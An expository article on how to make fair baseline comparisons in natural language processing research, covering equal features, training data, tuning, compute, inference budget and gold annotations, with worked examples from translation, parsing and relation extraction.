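# Fair baseline comparisons in natural language processing: equal features, training data and decoder inputs

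## How a new language system is judged against an old one

Natural language processing is the part of computer science that deals with software for human language, such as programs that translate, summarize, answer questions, or sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Researchers who propose a new method usually argue for it by comparing it with an existing system or a simpler one, called the baseline. The reported gain is the new system's score minus the baseline's score, as printed in the paper.

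A reported gain over an older system supports the new method only to the extent that the two systems were otherwise alike, and often they were not. A system that was trained on more text, or whose developers tried more settings, tends to score higher even if it contains no new idea. Deciding what must match for a baseline to be comparable requires some knowledge of how these experiments are run and what their scores mean.

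### A translation experiment

The Transformer, the neural-network design behind most of today's language models, first appeared in a translation experiment, and translation papers still follow much the same layout. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) used three separate collections of sentences to build and test a program that translates English into German. The training set held about 4.5 million English sentences with their German translations, and the training program adjusted the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make those translations more probable. The researchers compared settings on the development set, newstest2013. They computed the score in the results table on the test set, newstest2014, which has 3,003 sentences.

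Researchers keep the training, development and test sets separate because a model can do well on its training sentences by memorizing them, and because the setting that scores best out of twenty on the development set is probably ahead partly by luck. The test set avoids both problems as long as nobody uses it to choose a model or its settings.

Randomly assigning sentences to training, development and test sets is not enough to keep the sets separate. Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, built a translation system for an Amazonian language with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers, and their main text was the official translation of Brazil's constitution. They held out whole articles, 19 for development and 19 for testing, rather than single sentences, because neighbouring sentences in a legal text often repeat the same wording. They ran each model on the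 test sets once. To choose between configurations, they required three training runs from different random starting points, a rule they adopted after two results from single runs failed to replicate.

Before training, software cuts each sentence into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. Common words are usually one token and rare words several. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared English and German vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Features are the information a system receives about its input. The Transformer's features are the tokens and their positions. The preprint *Transformer++* (2020) describes a variant that also uses part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) and labels for names of people and places. The variant scores 32.1 on newstest2014, against 28.4 for the Transformer. The new design alone accounted for 1.8 of those 3.7 points, and the rest came with the extra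 features.

Vaswani and colleagues trained a base model with 65 million parameters for 12 hours on eight graphics processors, and a big one with 213 million for three and a half days. The decoder is the part that writes the translation. Theirs kept the four most promising partial translations at each step, a procedure known as beam search. A formula, BLEU, then compared the output with the reference, the human translation of the same sentence. Some rows of the resulting table:

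| System | BLEU, English to German | Training cost (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S, one model | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| MoE, one model | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

"Attention Is All You Need" reports a score of 28.4 BLEU for a single Transformer, a little over two points above the baseline's 26.36. That baseline is an ensemble, which pools the predictions of several trained ConvS2S models. A single ConvS2S model scores 25.16, so pooling added 1.2 points without any new idea, using eight times the computation. The comparison therefore favored the older system, and the Transformer still beat it with less than a third of the ensemble's training computation, which makes the result more convincing. Readers can tell this only because the paper lists training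 computation alongside the scores.

### Where the output ends

The Transformer has an autoregressive decoder. It writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the source sentence and on the tokens already written. Take the source "Thank you." and suppose the decoder emits "Danke", then "schön", then the full stop. At the fourth step the most probable token is a special end-of-sequence token, and the program halts. Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, write the probability of a translation Y with T tokens, given the source X, as a product:

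p(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(y_T₊₁ | y₁ … y_T, X)

The extra factor, number T + 1, is for the end-of-sequence token, so the same process that picks the words also determines the length of the output. If the decoder had emitted the full stop straight after "Danke", it would have stopped one token earlier, and the translation would have been just as correct.

A fixed-length decoder fills all its positions at once. The attraction is speed: Gu and colleagues measured 39 milliseconds per sentence for their parallel model and 607 for an autoregressive one with beam search. But the decoder cannot start until it has the number of positions, so the formula needs a new first factor:

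p(Y | X) = p(T | X) × p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | X) × … × p(y_T | X)

In a German translation of "Thank you.", two output positions allow "Danke." and three allow "Danke schön." or "Vielen Dank.", counting the period as a token. Four leave an extra position that the decoder must fill. A second weakness of the formula is that no position depends on what the others contain, so a model that gives probability to both three-token translations can also produce "Danke Dank." or "Vielen schön."

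A parallel translation model needs a set number of output positions before it starts translating. Gu and colleagues predicted how many German tokens each source token would produce; for "Thank", "you" and the full stop, counts of 2, 0 and 1 give a length of three. Other systems predict the length directly. Schmidt, Pires and colleagues (2022) point out in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation: A Call for Clarity* that such predictions can easily be too short or too long. The strongest parallel models they tested avoid predicting a length. They use twice as many positions as the source has tokens and fill the spare ones with blanks, which the software later deletes. An experimenter can also take the length from the reference translation, which changes the score.

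### What one point is worth

Accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly. How to interpret it depends on the number of questions in the test and the score that guessing would get. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 90 percent, chance in the selection of questions alone typically moves the figure by about one percentage point.

BLEU measures how many of the output's words, and of its sequences of up to four words, also occur in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. It runs from 0 to 100. A good translation can score badly because it uses different words from the reference. "Danke schön." and "Vielen Dank." both mean "thank you" but share only the full stop. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, used 6,530 pairs of systems to measure how often human judges prefer the system with the higher score. A lead of 1.06 BLEU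 corresponds to 65 percent agreement and a lead of 2.34 to 80 percent, but no lead reaches 90 percent on average over all the pairs. For a two-point lead, agreement is about 90 percent when one system is a revised version of the other, but only about 55 percent when unrelated teams built them. The score also depends on how the experimenter prepares the text before counting, and Schmidt and colleagues found that this alone can change it by up to 1.7 BLEU.

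COMET is a neural network trained on human quality ratings that scores an output using the source and the reference. Scores from the 2022 version run roughly from 0 to 1, and papers usually multiply them by 100. On that scale, a one-point lead is a much larger difference than a one-point lead in BLEU. Kocmi and colleagues match a COMET lead of 0.56 points to 80 percent agreement with human judgments.

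Both measures have since become less favoured in translation. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) compares how closely automatic scores follow human ratings in that year's main evaluation exercise. The better language-model judges reach about 0.83, against 0.74 for COMET's 2022 version and 0.73 for a variant of BLEU. WMT (2026), the annual conference that runs the field's main translation contest, warned entrants that many language pairs would have no human reference. For the pairs that do have references, WMT describes them as machine translations that people have post-edited or that software has selected and reviewed. Human evaluation decides the contest, though a year earlier the organizers still released an automatic ranking first. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that generate several translations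 and use a quality score to pick one. Most published evidence on unfair baselines is nevertheless reported in BLEU.

ROUGE is the usual score for summaries. It counts the words (ROUGE-1) or word pairs (ROUGE-2) that a summary shares with a reference summary, or the length of the longest series of words that both contain in the same order (ROUGE-L). Papers report it on a scale from 0 to 100. If both summaries are 50 words long, one point of ROUGE-1 is an average of half a shared word per summary. A reader would hardly notice that difference, but summarization papers often report gains of about that size.

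For programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, the common score is pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. On a test of 30 problems, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The score depends heavily on k. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt has a pass@1 of 20 percent and a pass@5 of 67 percent.

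### Four kinds of baseline

A score of 28.4 BLEU, or of 90 percent, means little until the reader knows what other systems could have reached it. A baseline provides that comparison, and the reported gain depends heavily on which kind of baseline the researchers choose.

The minimum standard for a new system is to beat a trivial rule that involves no learning. If 70 percent of film reviews are favourable, a program that always answers "favourable" is 70 percent accurate, and a classifier that is 72 percent accurate has learned very little. In news summarization, the usual rule is to copy the first three sentences of the article.

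A simple model with careful tuning is often much harder to beat. Carraro and colleagues cite the 2025 edition of AmericasNLP, a translation contest for Indigenous languages of the Americas. Its baseline was NLLB, a general multilingual translation model, further trained for the task. One team beat it for one language by 0.82 points on chrF++, a metric related to BLEU that compares characters as well as words.

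Authors may also compare a new system with the previous best system, or with their own system without the new part. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) makes both comparisons. The new part was attention, a mechanism that reweights the source words at each step of the translation. To test whether attention helps, the paper compares the system with and without it and reports a gain of 5.0 BLEU. To test whether the finished system is ahead of its rivals, it compares an ensemble of eight models with the previous best system and reports a gain of 1.4. The 5.0 figure depends on the choice of baseline. The version without attention already included two known refinements worth 2.7 points together, and measured against a version without them, the gain would have been 7.7.

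Removing one part of a system to measure its effect can mislead if the comparison also removes something else. Carraro and colleagues trained a translation system to use a glossary and measured how many glossary terms it translated as listed. The system scored 66.2 percent when the sentences it had to translate included glossary hints. A version without the glossary training scored 51.5 percent, but it received no hints. Without hints, the full system scored 54.5 percent, so the training by itself accounted for only 3.0 of the 14.7 points between the first two scores. Carraro and colleagues say they did not test the version without glossary training with hints.

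The same baseline can also have different scores in different papers. On English-to-German newstest2014, the base Transformer has 27.3 BLEU in the original paper. Zhang, Xiong and Su (2018), in *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network*, obtained 26.37 from a Transformer with the same layer sizes. Schmidt and colleagues obtained 26.8, and Gu and colleagues, who left out one of the original training refinements, obtained 23.45. Some of the spread may come from differences in how each group computed BLEU. Still, a new system with 27.0 would score below the original Transformer but three and a half points above Gu and colleagues' version. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, add that authors choose which competitors to list and usually do the re-scoring themselves, which leaves room for favourable choices at both stages.

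Contest rules remove some of these differences. WMT has a constrained track for models under 20 billion parameters with openly released weights, and these compete only against each other. It no longer restricts training data, however, so two constrained entries can still differ there. Anything other than the method that can raise a score is a resource, and two rows of a results table can differ in any of the following:

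- Features: tokens only, or also grammatical tags and other annotations, whether a program predicted them or a person supplied them.
- Training data: how much, from where, and whether the model learned from original human answers or from the outputs of another model.
- Tuning: how many settings the developers tried for each system. In Vaswani and colleagues' base model, switching off one setting (dropout, which silences random parts of the network during training) cost 1.2 BLEU on the development set.
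- Training compute: the size of the model, the length of training, and the number of models in an ensemble.
- Inference budget: the tokens, attempts or model calls that a system may spend on one test item. In the Hunyuan team's general translation tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rises from 84.3 to 94.1 out of 100 when it may reason in writing first. DeepSeek is itself one of the two judges behind that score; with a different model as judge, the rise is from 79.0 to 82.7.
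- Test-time information: hints, human-made labels, or anything taken from the reference, such as its length, that a system would not have in ordinary use.

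## What makes a baseline comparable

No two systems match in everything, so whether a baseline is comparable depends on the claim that a paper bases on its new system's gain. The baseline is comparable if it matches the new system in every resource that could have produced the gain even if the claim were false.

Papers make three kinds of claim and do not always distinguish them. A method claim is that an idea causes a higher score, for example that attention improves translation. A system claim is only that a finished system scores higher. A claim about potential is that one model would score higher than another after equal preparation, usually the same further training for the task.

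| Resource | Method claim | System claim | Claim about potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | equal | may differ | equal |
| Training data | equal | may differ | equal during preparation |
| Tuning | equal | may differ | equal during preparation |
| Training compute | equal | may differ | equal during preparation |
| Inference budget | equal | equal, or cost stated | equal |
| Test-time information | equal | only what users will have | equal |

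Someone who wants to install a translation system need not care whether it scores higher because of a new design or because it was trained on twice as much text. They do care whether it had hints during the test that ordinary sentences lack, since its score would then be a poor guide to how well it will work once installed. The table has one exception for method claims. When the new idea is itself a resource, such as a better way to choose training text, that resource has to differ and everything else has to match.

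### A lead that supports only one of the claims

ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that reads text for tasks such as classification and search and does not normally write any. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, compared it with older encoders, among them DeBERTaV3, which had led its size class in sentence understanding since 2021. Some of their results for the smaller versions:

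| Model | Sentence understanding (GLUE) | Matching code to its description (CodeSearchNet) | Speed (thousand tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.7 | 41.2 | 180.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 44.3 | 179.9 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 88.1 | 17.5 | 70.2 |
| ModernBERT | 88.4 | 56.4 | 148.1 |

A company that needs code search can use the CodeSearchNet scores as reported. ModernBERT scores 38.9 points higher than DeBERTaV3 and runs twice as fast, which is good support for a claim about the whole system.

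The same 38.9-point gap does not support a claim about the method. Warner and colleagues write that the result "was expected", because ModernBERT was the only encoder in the comparison with programming code in its training data. But code does not explain the whole gap, since BERT, an older design also trained without code, still scores 41.2. DeBERTaV3 does badly at this kind of search even on ordinary text, where it scores 20.2 and BERT scores 38.9. The gap therefore has at least two causes, and the table does not provide enough information to separate them.

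The same column doesn't support a claim about potential either, though the problem is less severe. The researchers fine-tuned every model for search, training it further on that task, before scoring it. But only one of the models had been trained on code during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. It is unknown how much of the lead would remain if DeBERTaV3 had also been trained on code.

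### From a results table to a cause

Authors rarely write out the reasoning that leads from a table to a method claim. It runs like this:

1. The new system scores higher than the baseline.
2. The two systems differ in nothing but the method.
3. The difference is larger than chance would produce.
4. Therefore the method caused the difference.

When a new system outscores a baseline, the baseline's reported score may be too low. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) documents this in a neighbouring field, where models learn from networks of connected items. In 67.1 percent of the papers analysed, at least one method had a result significantly worse than a value another paper had already published for it. Stoltz and colleagues cite McGreivy and Hakim's review of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods.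 Sixty of the 76 underreported how well the standard methods perform. Correcting the baseline in such a paper may shrink or eliminate the gain.

A comparison between two methods is fair only if nothing else differs. ModernBERT's English results don't meet this condition because its training data differed from DeBERTaV3's. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, set out to fix this using French models. They already had a French model built on the DeBERTaV3 design, so they trained a French ModernBERT on the same 275 billion tokens and tested both on five tasks. The DeBERTaV3 model won all five. On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, it scored 84.82 and ModernBERT 83.28. Equal training data thus reversed the order seen in English, where ModernBERT had led by 0.3 points on GLUE. The French tasks differ from the English ones,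 and the experiment cannot prove that training data produced the English lead, but it removes most of the reason for crediting the new design with better accuracy.

Even here the resources were not all equal. The French ModernBERT trained on a trillion tokens, about three passes through the collection, while the DeBERTaV3 model made a single pass. Yet ModernBERT needed only about 1,300 processor-hours, against about 2,700 for DeBERTaV3. When one model trains so much faster than the other, no experiment can equalize both the amount of text and the computing time, so "learns more from the same text" and "learns more in the same computing time" are separate claims. Antoun and colleagues give good evidence that DeBERTaV3 learns more from the same text, since it performed better despite training on less. They did not compare the models at equal computing time, and they add that much of ModernBERT's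 speed comes from engineering that DeBERTaV3 did not yet have.

To gauge the effect of chance, they fine-tuned each model five times from different random starting points and reported the spread. On XNLI, the two designs are 1.54 points apart with spreads of 0.54 and 0.34, so luck in fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. On PAWS-X, a test of recognizing paraphrases, the gap is only 0.27 with spreads of 0.45 and 0.22, so the result could easily have gone the other way. All five runs of each design use the same pretrained model, so the spreads don't include variation from pretraining.

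If two systems differ only in method and chance is ruled out, a difference in their scores can still be attributed only to the method as a whole, and new methods tend to combine several changes. ModernBERT, for example, changes how the network encodes word positions, how it spreads attention over a long text, and several smaller things.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, an early statement of the problem, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) list "failure to identify the sources of empirical gains" among four bad habits of the field. They describe papers that propose many changes at once without removing them one by one to see which matter. Sometimes a single change produced the entire gain. Readers then believe that every change was necessary, and the authors seem to have done more than they did.

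Lipton and Steinhardt's main example is the LSTM, a network from 1997 that reads text one word at a time. A series of papers had reported gains over it from more complex designs. When Melis and colleagues tuned the old and new designs equally, the plain LSTM performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that others had made similar complaints before them. In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues found that papers on document search kept beating the same weak baselines, so a long run of reported improvements produced very little overall progress. Lipton and Steinhardt advise authors to ask "what worked?" and "why?" as well as "how well?".

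### Two grids with the same reported gain

Researchers often introduce a new method and extra training data together. The two grids below use invented scores. In both, the paper compares its new method, trained with the extra data, to the old method trained without it.

| | Old data | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Grid A, old method | 70 | 76 |
| Grid A, new method | 72 | 79 |
| Grid B, old method | 70 | 80 |
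| Grid B, new method | 72 | 79 |

The reported gain is 79 − 70 = 9 points in both grids. In Grid A, the matched gain is 72 − 70 = 2 points with the old data and 79 − 76 = 3 points with the extra data. The new method helps in both cases, but most of the 9 points come from the extra data. In Grid B, the matched gain is again 2 points with the old data, but it is 79 − 80 = −1 with the extra data, so the old method is better for anyone who has that data.

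The grids differ only in the score for the old method with the extra data. Papers often leave out that comparison and instead run the new method without the extra data, which scores 72 in both grids. A reader who sees 70, 72 and 79 would conclude that the method adds 2 points and the data adds 7, and could not tell that in Grid B the new method lowers the score when the extra data is used.

The French experiment has the same gap. Antoun and colleagues also trained ModernBERT on a larger, filtered collection, which raised its XNLI score from 83.28 to 83.66. They did not train the DeBERTaV3 design on that collection, so we can't tell from their results which design gains more from it.

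Even a complete grid does not determine how to divide the 9 points between the method and the data. If the method changes first in Grid A, the score goes from 70 to 72 to 79, so the method gets 2 points and the data get 7. If the data change first, the score goes from 70 to 76 to 79, so the data get 6 points and the method gets 3. In Grid B, the method gets 2 points if it changes first and −1 if it changes second. Both orders add up to 9 points, but they divide them differently because the extra data improve the two methods by different amounts. In Grid A, the extra data add 6 points to the old method and 7 to the new one, and in Grid B they add 10 and 7. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and it is counted toward whichever factor changes second.

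*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes this dependence on order for image recognition and takes the usual way out, which is to average over all the orders. The average is called the Shapley value, after the game theorist who proposed it in 1953. With two factors it comes to

method's share = ½ × [(gain with old data) + (gain with extra data)]

In Grid A the method gets 2.5 points and the data 6.5. In Grid B the shares are 0.5 and 8.5. They still add up to 9, and they no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of order. With three factors there are six orders to average. For the improvement from AlexNet, a 2012 network, to the later BiT-L, the paper credits 40.8 percent to algorithms, 47.2 percent to computation and 12.1 percent to data. The reliability of those shares depends on a fitted formula that predicts the accuracy of combinations nobody trained.

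Averaging over conditions assigns credit consistently but can hide whether a method helps in a particular condition. In Grid B, the method earns half a point of credit although it lowers the score of anyone who has the extra data. Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Who's responsible?*, object to papers that credit the algorithm with the whole gap over a baseline, and they propose averaging over training sets of every size. On three disease-prediction tasks, their average gave a random forest positive credit over logistic regression, a simpler classifier, even though the random forest did not have the better test score when all the data was used. Such an average describes how a method does across many conditions, so a reader choosing a method for one condition needs the method's and the baseline's scores in that condition.

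Improvements can also interact so strongly that their separate gains don't predict their combined gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much training computation each of several well-known improvements to language models saves. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that a modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less computation than an LSTM, but applying all the changes together saved only 7.9 times. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also depended on the target quality, rising to 29 times at a stricter target. A gain measured in a matched comparison is therefore specific to the amounts of data and computation used.

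### Why identical settings can be unfair

Giving two systems the same settings can bias the comparison between them. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn (2017) reported that neural systems were worse than the older statistical ones when training data were scarce and better when data were plentiful. *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) traced the poor results to neural systems that had not been adapted to small datasets. With suitable settings, neural translation outperformed statistical translation with as little as 100,000 words of parallel text.

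The clearest measurements concern optimizers, the rules by which a training program adjusts a model's parameters. The standard one is AdamW, and many papers have claimed that a replacement trains language models 1.4 to 2 times faster. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten replacements in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They found that weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer, so using the same value for both puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Several of the earlier papers had trained AdamW with a recipe taken from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, a gain as large as most of the claimed speedups.

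Researchers therefore have to choose each method's settings with equal care. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a research network, recommends tuning a baseline as carefully as the proposed method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that papers should state the tuning budget, and warns that an unfair baseline can also make a good method look weak. Wen and colleagues varied one setting at a time for every optimizer, kept the best value, and repeated this until nothing improved. After this tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for the largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup was about 1.1 times.

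Researchers who tune every optimizer carefully can still rank them differently. Semenov and colleagues rank Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues, publishing at about the same time, found the opposite. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, explains the difference. Their runs used at least 0.4 million tokens per batch, while the most thoroughly tuned runs in the other study used at most 0.1 million. Each ranking may well be right for the hardware used.

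### When the old method cannot use the resource

Equalizing a resource can also hide a method's advantage. Diffusion language models start from a text with many positions blanked out and fill them in over several rounds, in no fixed order. Autoregressive models write from left to right, and they are better when there is plenty of fresh text and a normal amount of training. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that the order reverses when training repeats a limited collection many times, because the autoregressive models stop improving and begin to memorize while the diffusion models keep learning. A comparison that limited each model to a single pass over the data would not show this advantage.

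The remedy is to give both methods the resource, even if the old one can't benefit from it. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, using 10 billion tokens of Python code and enough computation to go through them about 150 times. With matched settings, their diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one. In the grids, this comparison belongs in the column with the larger resource, where the claimed advantage should appear.

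But matched settings bring back the earlier difficulty, since a model that repeats its data 150 times needs protection against memorizing. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion's advantage to token dropout, the random blanking of input tokens, which diffusion training does anyway. In its experiments, autoregressive models with dropout and weight decay did as well as diffusion models or better. Ni and colleagues also added noise to the autoregressive model, which helped but did not close the gap. The dispute is unresolved, but noise improved the autoregressive model in both papers, so a comparison that leaves it out overstates what diffusion contributes.

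### What equality costs

Running the missing comparison may mean training another large model, which a laboratory may not be able to afford. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge this objection, citing the 2012 paper on AlexNet, which combined several techniques without testing them separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but the result was so important and the experiments so expensive that waiting for the extra runs would probably have done the field more harm than good. They also grant that strict standards can delay unusual ideas, and that the people who invent a method need not be the ones who analyze it. They reply that most checks take only a few extra days, and that an idea that cannot meet the standard should still be published.

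Simple baselines are becoming easier to build. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) describes software that builds them without a human designer. On 12 of 36 prediction tasks, its baselines matched or beat the published deep-learning method. The software does not help when the baseline is itself a large model. Running the comparison on small models takes less compute, but the result may not hold for larger ones. In the optimizer results, an advantage of 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters had mostly disappeared at 1.2 billion.

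A laboratory that lacks the resources to retrain a baseline under matched conditions can still make the smaller claim that its system scores higher, which is often what users want to know. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, similarly distinguish improving an application from understanding a method, and they value both. They complain that the field rewards improvement and gives little credit for understanding. They also doubt that inventors can run a neutral comparison, since inventors usually know their own method much better than its competitors.

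That leaves the matched comparison to other people, who need a reason to do it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that machine-learning conferences open a track for refutations and critiques. One of their cases is a new optimizer that had apparently beaten the standard one. Another researcher found that the baseline had been tuned improperly, but left the finding on Twitter, saying publicly that the research community would not value a paper on the subject.

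## The same features and annotations

A system has a feature advantage when it receives an input signal that the other system does not, such as a dictionary entry, a part-of-speech tag, or a written definition of what to look for. Anyone who installs a translation system can also install a dictionary or a part-of-speech tagger, so a system claim can rest on a score obtained with these resources even if the baseline had none. A method claim still needs equal features. Gold annotations are labels that a person attached to the test sentences by hand. Giving them to only one system undermines both claims, because nobody will label the sentences that users enter.

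The value of a signal also depends on what the baseline already has. Smith, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2018), in *An Investigation of the Interactions Between Pre-Trained Word Embeddings, Character Models*, measured this with a dependency parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. In "The cat eats fish", "cat" links to "eats" as its subject and "fish" links to "eats" as its object. The usual score is the percentage of words that get both the right link and the right label. Averages over nine languages:

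| Parser | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 67.7 |
| With pretrained embeddings (word representations learned from unlabelled text) | 76.1 |
| With a character model (a network that reads each word's spelling) | 78.3 |
| With predicted part-of-speech tags | 75.9 |
| With embeddings and character model | 80.3 |
| With all three | 81.0 |

The gains from adding each signal alone sum to 27.2 points, but adding all three together gains only 13.3, because they all help mainly with rare words. Tags add 8.2 points to the plain parser but 0.7 to one that already has the other two signals. Researchers introducing tags could therefore report a gain more than ten times larger by using the plain parser as their baseline instead of the stronger one.

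### Gold tags in parsing

"They can fish" has two readings. If "can" is an auxiliary, "fish" is the main verb and the other two words link to it. If "can" means "put into tins", it is the main verb and "fish" is its object. Gold part-of-speech tags for "can" and "fish" determine the reading, and therefore how all three words link. A tagger has to predict those tags from the same sentence that the parser receives, and it tends to fail on cases that are also hard for the parser.

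Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021), in *What Taggers Fail to Learn, Parsers Need the Most*, trained one parser design on 11 languages with no tags, with predicted tags and with gold tags:

| Language | No tags | Predicted tags | Gold tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 93.15 | 92.72 | 95.30 |
| Tamil | 65.61 | 64.50 | 71.95 |
| Vietnamese | 58.43 | 60.09 | 70.87 |
| Average of all 11 | 77.52 | 77.72 | 81.79 |

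Predicted tags add 0.2 points on average, and gold tags add 4.3. If a paper tested its parser with gold tags and an equally good baseline with predicted tags, it would report a gain of about 4 points on average, and nearly 11 in Vietnamese, without any new idea.

The tagging programs tagged about 95 percent of words correctly, so most of the gold tags repeat what a program already provides. To see how much the other 5 percent matter, the researchers gave the parser gold tags only for the words that the tagger gets wrong and left the rest blank. This raised the average to 79.95 and produced more than half of the full gain. They also tried predicted tags with every mistake blanked out, which gave 79.61. They suggest building taggers that leave a word untagged when unsure. A real tagger would probably gain less, though, because blanking all the mistakes and nothing else requires the gold tags.

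More accurate tagging closes little of the gap. In *On the Frailty of Universal POS Tags for Neural UD Parsers* (2020), the same two researchers tested two parsers on four languages with taggers that were 97 to 98 percent accurate. Predicted tags changed the scores by less than one point, lowering them more often than raising them. In a test on nine other languages, gold tags helped one of the parsers about twice as much as the other. Giving both parsers gold tags treats them equally but can favour the one that relies more on tags, and their ranking may not hold with predicted tags.

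The benefit of gold tags varies. On English, *An Empirical Comparison of Parsing Methods for Stanford Dependencies* (2014) puts it at about one point. Scores also depend on which tagger produced the predicted tags. Smith and colleagues' full parser scored 80.2 with tags from one tagger, 81.0 with tags from another and 83.8 with gold tags, so two parsers using predicted tags should get them from the same tagger.

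### Gold entities

Systems that have to find things in a text before linking them gain far more from gold annotations. A coreference system, for example, first finds candidate expressions, called mentions, and then groups those that refer to the same thing, such as "Maria" and "her" in "Maria lost her keys". These systems are scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds).

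In *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (2017), replacing the system's own mentions with gold ones raised F1 by 17.5 points. The annotators had marked only expressions that share a referent with another expression, so the gold list gave the system both the boundaries of each mention and a guarantee that it had a partner. *Cross-document Coreference Resolution over Predicted Mentions* (2021) reports a drop of 26.6 points, from 81, when a system that links events across documents has to find its own mentions. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since tests with gold mentions count expressions that occur only once, which tests on raw text usually leave out.

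Relation extraction means finding pairs of entities that are related in a particular way, such as a drug and a disease it causes. Giorgi, Bader and Wang (2022), in *A sequence-to-sequence approach for document-level relation extraction*, built a system that works from raw text, but the published baselines all received gold entities (the correct entity annotations). To make the comparison fair, they added the gold entities before the text in their system's input. On CDR, a set of medical abstracts labelled by experts, their system scored 67.2 with these entities, against 69.4 for the best baseline. From raw text it scored 40.2, which would have made it look 29 points worse than the baseline.

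Some of that 27-point fall comes from strict scoring. A relation is correct only if the system lists every name that the text uses for each entity, and a system given gold entities can copy those names. When more than half of the names is enough, the fall shrinks to 14.8 points. Giorgi and colleagues also tried entities found by PubTator, an automatic tool for biomedical text. The score was 39.7, slightly below the score from raw text, so the benefit depended entirely on correct labels.

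Training on gold annotations gives no unfair advantage, because everyone who has the dataset has them. Zhong and Chen (2020), in *A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction*, trained their relation model on gold entities and tested it on entities their own program found. The model beat earlier systems by 1.7 to 2.8 points when it used the same pretrained encoders.

Clear names for different tests help readers avoid confusing them. *LLMBridge* (2026) describes the names used in work on bridging, the link between "the door" and a house mentioned earlier. The Basic setting supplies gold mentions and marks which of them need a link, the Full setting supplies only the gold mentions, and the End-to-end setting supplies raw text. The End-to-end setting is the most realistic but has received less attention.

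### Scoring rules that excuse part of the task

A lenient scoring rule can have much the same effect as gold entities, since it excuses a system from part of the work. Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2020), in *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!*, reviewed some twenty papers on systems that find both entities and relations, and found three rules in use. Take the sentence "Ada Lovelace lived in London":

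- Strict: the system must mark exactly "Ada Lovelace" and "London", label them as a person and a location, and name the relation.
- Boundaries: the marked words and the relation must be right, but the system may label London as a person.
- Relaxed: one correctly labelled word per entity is enough, so marking only "Lovelace" as a person would do.

The most common mistake was comparing a new system's Boundaries score with older systems' Strict scores, which Taillé et al. found in papers by Zheng et al., Luan et al. and Wadden et al. On CoNLL04, a set of news sentences, Gupta et al. used the Relaxed rule, dropped one entity type, divided the data differently and changed how scores were averaged across types. Nguyen and Verspoor later combined the Strict rule with some of those changes, so their results are not comparable with other Strict results.

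Sanh and colleagues described a Strict evaluation, but their code checked only the last word of each entity and ignored its type. They had also removed every sentence without a relation from the training and test data, which leaves a system fewer chances to report a relation that isn't there. Both problems are almost impossible to detect from the paper, and Taillé and colleagues found them by reading the code.

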